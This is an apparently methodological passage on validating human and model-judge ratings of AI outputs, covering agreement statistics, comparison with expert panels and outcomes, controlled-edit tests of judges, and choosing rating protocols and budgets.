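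An agreement figure needs a confidence interval, especially if one label is rare. If one of the two raters at the start of this section had changed a single label, kappa could have been 0.42 or 0.13 instead of 0.29. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.07 to 0.65, so 100 outputs give little evidence of whether these raters agree more often than they would by chance. With 1,000 outputs in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.18 to 0.40.

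Evaluators can also get an interval for kappa by bootstrapping. They draw 100 outputs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa. They do this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the outputs come in groups, they should draw whole groups, as Narayanan did with SummEval, which has 16 summaries of each article. Such an interval doesn't cover the uncertainty from using these particular raters.

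Each criterion needs its own agreement figure. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared each SummEval expert with the median of the other two. The average alpha was 0.749 for consistency with the source article but 0.416 for relevance, a difference that a single overall figure would hide. If raters worked in several rounds, readers also need to know the agreement in each round and whether the raters discussed the items or saw each other's answers between rounds.

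Studies should report how consistently raters repeat their own ratings alongside how well they agree with each other, and should state the time between ratings and the number of repeated items. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports both kinds of consistency, but measured raters' consistency with themselves on only five repeated questions.

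For the two raters and their 100 outputs, a report could read:

> Two raters labeled a random sample of 100 outputs as safe or unsafe, using the final instructions and without seeing each other's labels. Both chose "safe" for 90 outputs and "unsafe" for 2. They disagreed on the other 8, with each rater choosing "unsafe" for 4. Cohen's kappa was 0.29 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.65). Neither rater labeled any output twice, so their consistency over time is unknown.

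With those counts, readers can calculate AC1 or any other coefficient they prefer.

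## Testing whether the ratings track the construct

Agreement statistics can't separate the construct from a bias that all the raters share. Suppose a team rates how helpful a chatbot's home-repair answers are. Its construct statement defines helpfulness as the extent to which someone without training could use an answer to make the repair safely. Five raters score several hundred answers, and their average scores have a reliability of 0.85. The reliability could be just as high if all five had instead scored how confident the answers sounded.

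The team needs evidence from outside these ratings. It can review the instructions before rating begins, then compare the ratings with other people's ratings and with other measures. Checking the ratings against what happens to users takes longer, and testing them with controlled edits requires new versions of the answers.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert review of coverage | Criteria that are missing or don't belong | Whether raters apply the criteria |
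| A second rater panel | Two groups judging different things | Which group is right |
| Correlations with other measures | Scales that barely differ, or a missing relation | Whether the measures share a bias |
| An outside outcome | Whether the ratings predict what users need | Why a prediction fails |
| Controlled edits | Which changes raters notice | Faults that nobody thought to plant |

### Reviewing what the instructions cover

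The team gives its construct statement to a few plumbers and electricians, and to some people who have only attempted their own repairs. None of them helped write the instructions. Each reviewer lists what a helpful answer needs, then compares the list with the instructions. Reviewers who read the instructions first may check the items already there and overlook missing ones.

For the faucet, a plumber would probably list turning off the water and finding out what kind of faucet it is, since some have no rubber washer to replace. Instructions that mention only clear steps, the right tools and a polite tone would miss both.

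Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modernizing Ground Truth* that annotators who measure "student engagement" by counting raised hands can agree closely and still miss every student who is engaged but quiet. Thomas and colleagues also note that ratings that take more interpretation, such as how well a tutor supports a student, are harder to agree on but often more strongly associated with learning. Reviewers should therefore be wary of dropping a criterion just because raters find it difficult.

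A review covers only the written instructions, and raters may ignore part of them. The team can check this by asking raters to explain a sample of their scores. If the instructions mention safety but hardly any of the explanations do, the scores probably don't reflect safety. Experts can also overlook what beginners don't know. A plumber may not notice that a beginner would need to know what a valve seat is to follow an answer, so the reviewers should include beginners.

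### Comparing the ratings with another panel's

If the five raters are crowdworkers, the team could ask three plumbers to rate the same answers. SummEval, the dataset of rated news summaries, allows a similar comparison. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each of 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote for the same 100 articles. Narayanan also scored the summaries using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as a model judge, and correlated its scores with each panel's average.

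| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The judge would therefore seem fairly good or useless depending on which group's ratings it was compared with.

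When Narayanan compared versions of the judge from smallest to largest, the average correlation with the experts' ratings rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings never exceeded 0.053. Rater noise doesn't explain this gap, since both panels' averages were reliable (0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers on coherence). A weak judge doesn't explain it either, because the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

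#### Whether the ratings can tell systems apart

Narayanan then calculated how much of the variation in each panel's scores came from differences between the 16 systems. The statistic is called eta squared:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_j n_j(\bar{x}_j - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2} .$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of one summary, $\bar{x}_j$ is the average score of the $n_j$ summaries by system $j$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the scores. Suppose one system's two summaries score 4 and 5, and the other's score 1 and 2. Then $\eta^2$ is 0.9, because most of the variation is between the systems. If one system's summaries score 1 and 5 and the other's score 2 and 4, both systems average 3 and $\eta^2$ is 0.

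In SummEval, the system that wrote a summary explained a share ($\eta^2$) of 0.18 to 0.34 of the variance in the experts' scores, depending on the quality being rated, but only 0.006 to 0.012 in the crowdworkers' scores. Random scores would give about 0.009, so the crowd ratings are useless for ranking the systems. They did vary somewhat with the article, which had an $\eta^2$ of 0.11 to 0.16, compared with about 0.06 by chance.

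This test can show that a set of ratings is unsuitable for comparing systems, but passing it doesn't make the ratings valid. The systems' summaries differed so much in length that a rater who scored them by length alone would have passed easily, with an $\eta^2$ of about 0.34. The experts don't seem to have relied on length, since adjusting for it lowered their average $\eta^2$ only from 0.265 to 0.261.

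#### Why the panels differed

Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts' alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 in a second round, after they saw each other's scores, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. The panels differed in both procedure and expertise, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. But the second round can't explain why the crowd ratings failed to distinguish the systems, because the crowdworkers took no part in it.

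It is also odd that the crowdworkers agreed so well about something that had so little to do with the article or the system. A mix-up in the data could produce the same pattern. If each set of five crowd scores had been matched to the wrong summary of the same article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their scores would still vary by article, but the scores would be unrelated to the systems or the experts' ratings. Nothing in the published results shows that this happened. Narayanan confirmed the data's structure and reproduced the published agreement figures, but neither check would detect such a mix-up.

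Narayanan cites a similar divergence in machine translation, where professional translators marking errors ranked systems quite differently from crowdworkers giving overall scores. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed this kind of check for individual outputs, partly because many datasets merge their annotators' ratings into one reference score or use a single pool of annotators.

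The home-repair team should have both panels follow the same procedure and keep their ratings separate. The team needs to read any answers the panels disagree about. Plumbers probably know better whether a repair will work, and beginners know better whether they could follow the steps. Even if the panels agree, they may share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers.

### Measures that should and shouldn't agree

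*Convergent evidence* for validity is a strong correlation with another measure of the same or a closely related construct. *Discriminant evidence* is a weaker correlation with a measure of something else. The team's helpfulness scores should correlate strongly with a plumber's count of the correct steps in each answer, and less strongly with fluency scores.

#### Correcting for noise

Suppose helpfulness and fluency correlate at 0.60. This seems to leave plenty of room between them, but noise weakens the correlation. If the noise in one scale is independent of the noise in the other, only the reliable parts of the scores vary together. The observed correlation is then the correlation between those parts, multiplied by the square root of each scale's reliability. The *correction for attenuation* reverses this:

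$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_x R_y}} .$$

If the reliability is 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.75 for fluency, then

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{0.60}{\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.75}} = \frac{0.60}{0.725} = 0.83 .$$

Squaring 0.83 gives 0.69, so the two scales share about 69% of their reliable variance. The team therefore has little reason to report them as separate findings.

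The reliabilities must be for the same scores as the correlation. If the 0.60 is a correlation between averages over five raters, the formula requires the reliabilities of those averages. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the corresponding single-rater reliabilities would be about 0.32 and 0.38. Using these single-rater values would give a corrected correlation of about 1.7, which is impossible.

A smaller version of this error is harder to notice. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects the correlations between seven scales in human questionnaire data. When the researchers repeated the calculation with 16 shorter subscales, the reliabilities were too low, so the corrected correlations came out too high.

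#### When raters make the same error on both scales

The correction also fails if the same people rate answers on both scales and carry their errors from one to the other. A rater who dislikes an answer may mark it down for both helpfulness and fluency. The errors are then no longer independent, and they produce some of the observed correlation.

If the errors on the two scales correlate at 0.50, they contribute $0.50 \times \sqrt{0.30 \times 0.25}$, or 0.137, to the observed 0.60. Removing this contribution before correcting gives

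$$\frac{0.60 - 0.137}{0.725} = 0.64 .$$

The standard formula's 0.83 would therefore make the scales look much more alike than they are. The team can avoid this by having one group rate helpfulness and another rate fluency. Separate groups don't remove a bias that all the raters share, though. If both groups reward a confident tone, the formula counts that preference as part of what the scales reliably measure.

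The correction can't detect ratings that measure the wrong construct either. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raises the SummEval judge's coherence correlation from 0.57 to 0.64 with the experts and from 0.030 to 0.033 with the crowdworkers. As Narayanan argues, both panels are reliable, so the correction gives no sign that anything is wrong.

#### Strong and weak correlations can both mislead

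Two scales may correlate strongly because the qualities they measure tend to occur together. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined scores for different traits of the same essays. The human raters' scores correlated at 0.54 to 0.74, but this doesn't prove a halo effect, because good writers tend to do well on several traits. The paper then measured the correlation that remained after a statistical model had accounted for the essays' overall quality. The apparent size of the halo depended heavily on the analysis. For the same human raters, the remaining correlation was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the analysis included only human scores, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the LLM judges' scores.

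A weak convergent correlation may come from a noisy reference. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares model judges with workers' ratings, but the average ratings for each occupation had an estimated reliability of only 0.093. Even an error-free measure of each occupation's score would be expected to correlate with those averages at only about 0.30. The reliability estimate is uncertain, and its reported interval implies a maximum expected correlation between about 0.14 and 0.40. The estimate also mixes differences between raters with differences between the tasks they rated.

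Such a maximum describes an ideal model, and a typical human rater can fall far short of it. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates one figure for an ideal model and another for how well a typical rater agrees with the rest. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the fluency of language learners. Their average was so reliable that a perfect scorer could have correlated 0.99 with it, but a single rater correlated only about 0.62. An automated scorer that reached 0.70 would be well short of the maximum but would match the average better than a single trained rater.

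### Predicting what happens afterward

The home-repair team could ask users a week later whether the faucet still drips, and check whether the higher-rated answers led to more successful repairs. This is closer to what the team cares about than another opinion, but it is an imperfect measure. Some people will have called a plumber, some will be handy enough to succeed with a bad answer, and those whose repairs went badly wrong may not reply.

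#### Ratings of teaching and what students learned

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) tested ratings of teaching against student learning. They had 16 language models read transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade math lessons in the United States and rate aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with students' mistakes. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video.

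Hardy and Kim compared the models' ratings of lessons with an outside criterion, each teacher's *value-added* score. This score estimates how much more or less a teacher's students improved over a year than expected, given their earlier achievement and other circumstances. For pairs of lessons, Hardy and Kim checked whether the lesson a model rated higher was taught by the teacher with the higher value-added score. They measured this agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if all the pairs are in the same order and −1 if all are reversed.

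Models that agreed more closely with the experts did not predict learning correspondingly better, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively associated with it. Combining models didn't help. When the researchers kept only the ratings on which three models agreed, the relation with learning often got worse. The models' ratings resembled one another more than they resembled the experts', and a model's ratings of different aspects of teaching were more strongly correlated than the experts' were. A developer who checked only agreement between models would have misjudged how good the ratings were.

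#### How good the criterion is

Value-added scores are widely used to estimate teachers' effects, but they are very noisy. They cover a whole year, while each rating covers part of one lesson. Hardy and Kim compare their accuracy to that of predicting a baseball pitcher's statistics from one season to the next.

Even the experts' ratings barely predicted the value-added scores. In Hardy and Kim's preliminary checks, the experts' tau with those scores was 0.12 for precise mathematical language, 0.07 for managing behavior, and 0.02 for classroom dialogue and for dealing with mistakes. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.02 means that 51% of pairs were in the same order. For the last two aspects, a model that fails to predict learning may be no worse than the experts.

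The negative results are more worrying, because independent noise in a criterion pulls a correlation toward zero but doesn't reverse it. Some could be due to chance, or to classroom differences that the value-added scores didn't account for. Hardy and Kim acknowledge that the test set may have hidden confounders, but report that their conclusions held in further analyses that adjusted for some of them.

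Value-added scores would be incomplete even without noise, because they cover only the learning that the tests measure. A teacher who makes children enjoy math may get no credit for it. If the construct is good teaching, broadly defined, a weak correlation between the ratings and test gains could reflect a problem with the ratings, the criterion or both.

The experts' ratings also have weaknesses. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025), an earlier study of classroom ratings, found that some models appeared better than humans on standard metrics. Using methods that allowed for unreliable human labels, it then found spurious correlations and racial biases in both the models and the human raters.

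#### When the outcome is another rating

Some outcomes still depend on people's opinions. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether experts can tell how good a research idea is before anyone has tried it. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for language-technology projects, 24 from a language model and 19 from people. The projects took about 100 hours on average. One group of experts had scored the ideas beforehand, and another scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

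| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected effectiveness, before the work | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness, after the work | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall, before the work | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall, after the work | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and ended up with lower average scores than the human ideas, although the difference wasn't statistically significant when the researchers treated each project as one data point. The early scores also did little to identify the better ideas within each group. The correlation between expected and later effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. For excitement, the correlation among the AI ideas was −0.32. With 24 ideas, the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.09, so this result doesn't show that exciting ideas turned out worse.

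Reviewers' written comments help explain why the early scores predicted outcomes so poorly. Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed that the proposed method would succeed and rarely considered problems such as missing comparisons or high computing costs. Once they could see the results, they noticed many more weaknesses. Comparing the early scores with outcomes exposed gaps in what the scores covered, which a review of the scoring form might have missed.

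The later scores are a better criterion for some qualities than for others. Effectiveness depends largely on whether the method beat the alternatives, which reviewers could see in the results. Novelty is still a matter of judgment, and reviewers before and after the work may share the same tastes. Each project also had only four or five reviews, and its score depended partly on how well the researcher carried it out.

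### Editing an output to see whether the rating changes

When ratings fail to predict an outcome, the evaluators may not know what the raters missed. Controlled edits are more specific, because the evaluators know exactly what changed. Outputs built at different quality levels, such as those the lawyers judged, usually differ in several ways at once. The home-repair team could make these edits to the faucet answer:

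| Edit | Effect on a valid helpfulness rating |
| --- | --- |
| Delete the step that turns off the water | It falls |
| Change "a quarter turn" to "four full turns" | It falls |
| Put the list of tools in alphabetical order | None |
| Add a cheerful greeting | None |
| Add three sentences on the history of faucets | Depends on whether unnecessary reading counts |

Someone who knows about plumbing should confirm the expected effects before the test. If the raters are people, each should see only one version, or the edit will be obvious.

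#### Seven judges and overstated claims

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran this kind of test on seven model judges. (They are a different group from the developers of CalibratedRubric.) The construct was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A valid judge has to keep its verdict when an edit preserves the construct and change it when an edit changes the construct. Chen and colleagues measured how often the judges did each:

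$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{construct preserved}), \qquad R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{construct changed}) .$$

The edits that changed the construct made a claim too broad or too strong. For example, if a study found that a filter may reduce lead in some homes, an edit might replace "some homes" with "all homes" or delete "may". The edits that preserved the construct changed only the format, the formality or the order of the clauses.

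One language model wrote the edits and another checked them. Three people then decided, without knowing which sentence was the original, whether one version claimed more than the evidence supported. This avoided testing models against labels from other models. Of 478 edited pairs, the researchers kept 246 that changed the construct and 96 that preserved it.

The seven judges averaged 0.945 on $S$ and 0.319 on $R$. They kept their verdicts for nearly all the harmless edits, but also for about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest $R$, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093.

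The judges were better at noticing broader claims ($R = 0.383$) than stronger ones ($R = 0.262$), and all seven showed this pattern. They reacted to 44.5% of the edits that turned a word like "some" into "all", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

#### Why both numbers are necessary

A judge that gives every answer a 4 never changes its verdict, so its $S$ is 1 and its $R$ is 0. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit, even a moved comma, has an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1. Both judges are useless and average 0.5, but each has a perfect score on one measure, so a high $S$ or a high $R$ alone doesn't show that a judge is valid.

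The seven judges changed their verdicts for 31.9% of the edits that changed the construct and 5.5% of those that preserved it. Judges that changed their verdicts at random would do so equally often for both kinds of edit, so these judges were responding to the construct. However, they responded much too weakly for anyone to rely on them to catch overstated claims.

The two numbers also depend on how much a judge's grade must change to count as a new verdict. A lower cutoff raises $R$ but lowers $S$. To compare the judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each for a graded score and chose a cutoff at which its $S$ was at least 0.90, so the high average $S$ is partly a result of the design. $R$ may understate how much the judges detected, because a judge that detected an edit but changed its grade by less than the cutoff counted as not reacting.

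#### What the edits left out

Chen and colleagues also planned to test edits that only made a sentence longer, by padding it or adding a redundant clause. They dropped these edits because the three annotators disagreed too much about whether they changed the claim. One annotator thought that a more precise description did change it. The value of $S$ therefore doesn't cover length bias, one of the best-known biases in model judges.

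The construct is also narrow. A judge that misses a deleted "may" in a scientific claim might still notice that a repair answer has left out the water valve. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of faults in 2,400 edited answers, including factual errors, failures to follow instructions and faulty reasoning. On average, the five judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current judges, but the home-repair team could use the same method with faults that matter for repairs.

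### Human labels that surface features can predict

Evaluators often test a judge by how well it agrees with existing human labels, which works only if the labels depend on the construct. Chen and colleagues tried to predict the labels in several public datasets from surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. Their simple classifiers received the same two answers as the human voters but could not check whether either was correct.

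On MT-Bench, the classifiers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes, where guessing would give 50%. Agreeing with people on two-thirds of these pairs therefore does not show that a judge can assess an answer's content. Norman and colleagues' judges matched MT-Bench's experts on 79% to 85% of pairs, excluding ties, but surface features could account for roughly half of the best judge's advantage over guessing. This comparison is rough because the two studies may not have used exactly the same votes, and a judge may choose the same answer as a classifier for a better reason.

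The 67.4% doesn't prove that the voters were careless. Longer answers may often be more complete, and stronger models may have a recognizable style. Short strings of characters also carry some meaning, so the classifiers had some information about content. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people preferred the surface features themselves or qualities that came with them. Either way, agreement with these votes is weak evidence that a judge has understood the answers.

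A simple length control may not stop length from predicting which answer is preferred. RewardBench, a dataset for testing models that predict human preferences, had a length control, but the preferred answer was more often the shorter one, so always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, which presents its answers in three styles, was harder to predict, and the surface classifiers got only 54.7% right.

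Evaluators who use such labels should report a surface classifier's score on them alongside the judge's. They can also look separately at the pairs where the classifier disagrees with the human vote, about a third of the MT-Bench pairs that Chen and colleagues used. A judge that does well overall but poorly on those pairs is probably relying on the same surface features as the classifier. For the home-repair team, the most useful pairs would be those in which only the shorter, plainer answer stops the drip.

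## Choosing a protocol when agreement and validity pull apart

A railway company has to decide whether to replace its chatbot for passengers' questions with a newer one. Its evaluators have two protocols for scoring answers from 0 to 10. Under the strict protocol, raters check each answer for ten points, such as whether it names the ticket type and explains the refund rule. Under the loose protocol, they judge how much the answer would help the passenger. Raters agree more under the strict protocol. But when the evaluators cut unnecessary sentences from some answers, the strict scores fell. This bias against shorter answers puts the new chatbot at a disadvantage, because it writes shorter answers than the old one. The evaluators have to decide whether the better agreement outweighs the bias.

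### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down the decision that the ratings will inform, and which mistakes would cost the most.
2. Keep at least two protocols, preferably ones that would go wrong in different ways.
3. Before anyone drafts instructions, set aside some items at random for a pilot and others for the final evaluation. Use only the remaining items to revise the instructions.
4. Finalize the instructions and run a *crossed pilot*, in which every output gets ratings under every protocol. Assign each rater to one protocol at random.
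5. Estimate each protocol's rater noise and shared bias.
6. Calculate how often each protocol would lead to the wrong decision with the number of items the team can afford.
7. Choose a protocol by a rule that the team wrote down before the pilot.

A team that tightens one set of instructions until raters agree needs a second protocol to compare the result with. The pilot uses the same outputs for both protocols, because otherwise one could look more reliable just because its outputs were easier to rate. Each rater works under only one protocol, since someone who has used the list will probably remember its points when giving an overall score. At least two people should rate each output under each protocol so that the evaluators can separate rater noise from real differences between answers.

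The same rater should also score both chatbots' answers to a question, so that a strict rater marks both down. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated evaluations of translation systems using nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. They measured how often a repeat confirmed every significant difference the first evaluation found. For English to German, giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled this rate compared with assigning translations freely.

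### Comparing two chatbots whose true difference is 0.30

Suppose the new chatbot's answers are really 0.30 points better on average. For each question, a rater scores both answers, and the evaluators subtract the old chatbot's score from the new one's. Under the strict protocol, these differences have a standard deviation of 1.0 and an expected average of 0.10, so the bias is −0.20. Under the loose protocol, they have a standard deviation of 2.0 and no bias.

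The mean squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. With one rater per question and $n$ questions, this gives

$$\text{strict: } 0.04 + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{loose: } \frac{4}{n} .$$

The two are equal when $3/n = 0.04$, at 75 questions.

| Questions | Strict | Loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| 75 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.020 |

The strict protocol therefore estimates the difference more accurately with 50 questions, but the loose protocol is more accurate with 200. Adding questions reduces the loose protocol's error toward zero, while the strict protocol's error cannot fall below 0.04.

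But the company mainly wants to know which chatbot is better, and the protocol with the smaller mean squared error can be worse at that. If the estimates are normally distributed, the strict protocol picks the wrong chatbot 24% of the time with 50 questions, and the loose one 14%. The strict protocol does worse because its bias favors the old chatbot, and the same bias would help if the old chatbot were better by 0.30.

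| True difference | Wrong choice with 50 questions, strict | Loose | Wrong choice with 200 questions, strict | Loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New chatbot better by 0.30 | 24% | 14% | 8% | 2% |
| Old chatbot better by 0.30 | under 0.1% | 14% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| Average | 12% | 14% | 4% | 2% |

The evaluators don't know which chatbot is better, so they should average each protocol's results over the differences they consider plausible. If these two are equally likely, the strict protocol is slightly better with 50 questions and the loose one is better with 200. The break-even point is about 75, which matches the earlier one only by coincidence. If the new chatbot is better by only 0.10, the strict protocol gets worse with more data, choosing wrongly 76% of the time with 50 questions and 92% with 200. That mistake would harm passengers less, though, so the evaluators may want to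 weight each mistake by its size.

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) found the same trade-off in real data. It compared human scores with automatic metrics, which are steady but biased, on 1,324 pairs of translation systems. BERTScore, which measures how similar a translation is to a human one, picked the better system as often as an average of 600 human judgments per system did. On news summaries, the metrics had much larger biases. The best metrics disagreed with the human ranking on about 30% of pairs, while repeated human evaluations disagreed with each other on about 7%.

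#### Estimating the bias

To estimate the bias in the strict raters' comparison of the chatbots, the evaluators need scores they trust more. Suppose experienced ticket agents look up the correct advice for 100 of the pilot questions and score both chatbots' answers. For each question, the evaluators take the difference between the chatbots' scores from the strict raters and subtract the same difference from the agents. If the results average −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is $0.8/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.08, and the 95% interval for the bias is about −0.36 to −0.04.

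The two protocols have the same mean squared error when $n = 3/\text{bias}^2$, so with this range for the bias, the break-even point could be anywhere from 23 questions to nearly 1,900. The square of the estimated bias also overstates the true squared bias on average, because estimation error adds to it. Subtracting the squared standard error corrects for this and gives 0.034 instead of 0.040.

Using the loose protocol as the reference would be much less precise. If its ratings were unrelated to the strict ones, the standard error with 100 questions would be $\sqrt{(1 + 4)/100}$, or 0.22, and the interval would run from −0.64 to 0.24. A pilot large enough to measure the bias this way would usually be large enough to compare the chatbots with the loose protocol alone.

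The estimate also applies only to these two chatbots. The strict protocol favors longer answers, so its bias depends on how much the chatbots' answers differ in length. The evaluators will have to estimate the bias again for the next version.

#### When no trusted reference exists

A crossed pilot can still show that two protocols measure different things. In the sweater example, two raters' scores correlated 0.45 under the loose protocol and 0.85 under the strict one. If the protocols' biases are independent, scores from a rater using the loose protocol correlate 0.45 with scores from a rater using the strict one. Correcting for noise raises this to 0.72, where 1 would mean that both protocols measure the same thing. So at least one protocol has a bias that the other lacks, but the pilot can't show which, and it can't detect a bias that both share.

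The evaluators can use planted faults to help decide which protocol to trust, and they can also check whether the choice changes the conclusion. If both protocols favor the new chatbot and their likely biases run in opposite directions, the company can be fairly confident in replacing the old one. If the protocols disagree, the evaluators should report both results and say how large a bias would reverse each. The company could then try the new chatbot with some passengers and count how many still have to phone.

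Which reference to trust is partly a choice. Wei and Jia treat crowdworkers' and researchers' scores as unbiased, but they note that using professional linguists or collecting human judgments differently can change how the same translation systems rank.

#### Writing down the rule

The railway company's rule might read:

> The company will replace the chatbot if the new one scores higher on 200 questions that nobody used in drafting the instructions or in the pilot. The evaluators will use the protocol that would pick the wrong chatbot less often, averaged over true differences of −0.30 and 0.30, regardless of which protocol has higher agreement between raters. They will estimate bias from 100 questions scored by ticket agents. If different values within the 95% interval for the bias would favor different protocols, they will use the loose protocol.

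The choice of protocol changes within the interval above. At a bias of −0.04, the strict protocol would make fewer mistakes, but at −0.36 it would usually pick the old chatbot even if the new one were better by 0.30. The rule therefore selects the loose protocol. This is a sensible default because the company can later reduce noise, but not bias, by adding questions.

Writing the rule first prevents the evaluators from choosing whichever protocol favors the chatbot they like and from going back to agreement as a tiebreaker.

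### Dividing a fixed budget

The company can spend its budget on more questions, more raters per question or better-qualified raters. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for the error in a comparison of systems when $n_r$ raters all score the same $n_i$ items:

$$\text{error variance} = \frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sr}}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_r} .$$

The first term comes from systems doing better on some items than on others, the second from raters favoring particular systems, and the third from everything else, including noise. Adding items doesn't reduce the second term. Suppose the three variances are 0.60, 0.02 and 1.40, and the company can afford 600 ratings of each chatbot.

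| Arrangement | Error variance |
| --- | --- |
| One rater scores 600 questions | 0.023 |
| Five raters all score the same 120 questions | 0.011 |
| Twenty raters each score 30 different questions | 0.004 |

The last arrangement has the most raters but only one rating per question, and its error is $0.60/600 + 0.02/20 + 1.40/600$. Using more raters is therefore different from collecting more ratings per item, and people can easily confuse the two when giving advice about budgets.

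#### More items or more ratings per item

To rank systems, evaluators should usually rate more items rather than rate the same items repeatedly. In their simulations, Riley and colleagues consistently got more stable rankings from rating each document once than from rating half as many documents twice. They also recommend dividing the work equally among raters, though only one of their two datasets supported this.

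In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a similar result for choosing the more accurate of two yes/no classifiers. It is better to label more items once than to label fewer items several times and take the majority. If each label is right 75% of the time, the majority of three is right 84% of the time, which makes the better classifier's expected lead in measured accuracy about 1.4 times as large. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items reduces the noise by a larger factor, $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. The proof covers large budgets, and they found no exception among nearly five billion settings with smaller ones.

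Dorner and Hardt also note that the result may not hold when items are expensive, when evaluators need a classifier's exact accuracy, or when labels are wrong more often on items that the better classifier gets right, which is a form of shared bias. The proof also assumes that most annotators would label each item correctly, so they recommend first collecting several labels on a small sample to improve the instructions and the choice of annotators.

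Repeated ratings are more useful when evaluators want to know how opinions are distributed. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used patterns from real datasets to simulate a model that answered as people did and a slightly worse one. They looked for the smallest number of ratings that could distinguish the two. They measured each model's accuracy against the most common human answer and how closely it matched the full distribution of human answers.

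| Data | Ratings needed for accuracy (per item) | Ratings needed for the distribution (per item) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive language in 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

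The total numbers of ratings are encouragingly small, but the numbers per item need caution. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers only eight comments, which can't represent social media. Eight are enough in the simulation because the worse model has the same proportion of error in every item. The best number of ratings per item also depends on the statistical criterion. For the distribution of toxicity ratings, 120 per comment gave the lowest p-value, but five gave the narrowest confidence interval. The researchers haven't checked their recommendations by collecting new ratings.

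That simulation also did not account for people who rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same four researchers, does. In the toxicity data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation took the batches into account, the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, still with one rating per comment.

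Comparing accuracy on the chatbot conversations now took 5,000 ratings, with 40 per conversation, instead of 1,000 with one per conversation. This conflicts with the usual advice. One possible reason is that the simulated models also give several answers per item, while Dorner and Hardt's classifiers give one.

The best way to spend a labeling budget also depends on the goal. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that, for broad coverage, spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 budget settings tested, 14 of them significantly. Repeated labels still helped predict what a panel would say about an item, but with diminishing returns. On one set of conversations labeled for emotion, the first extra vote reduced a measure of prediction error by 0.583 and the second by 0.221.

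Evaluators can also collect the wrong kind of label for what they want to estimate. *The RAT* (2026) studied chatbots that retrieve documents before answering. Labeling whether the retrieval had worked gave 58% to 66% as much information as labeling everything did about how often a chatbot followed its policy. But the same labels hardly improved estimates of how often it completed its task.

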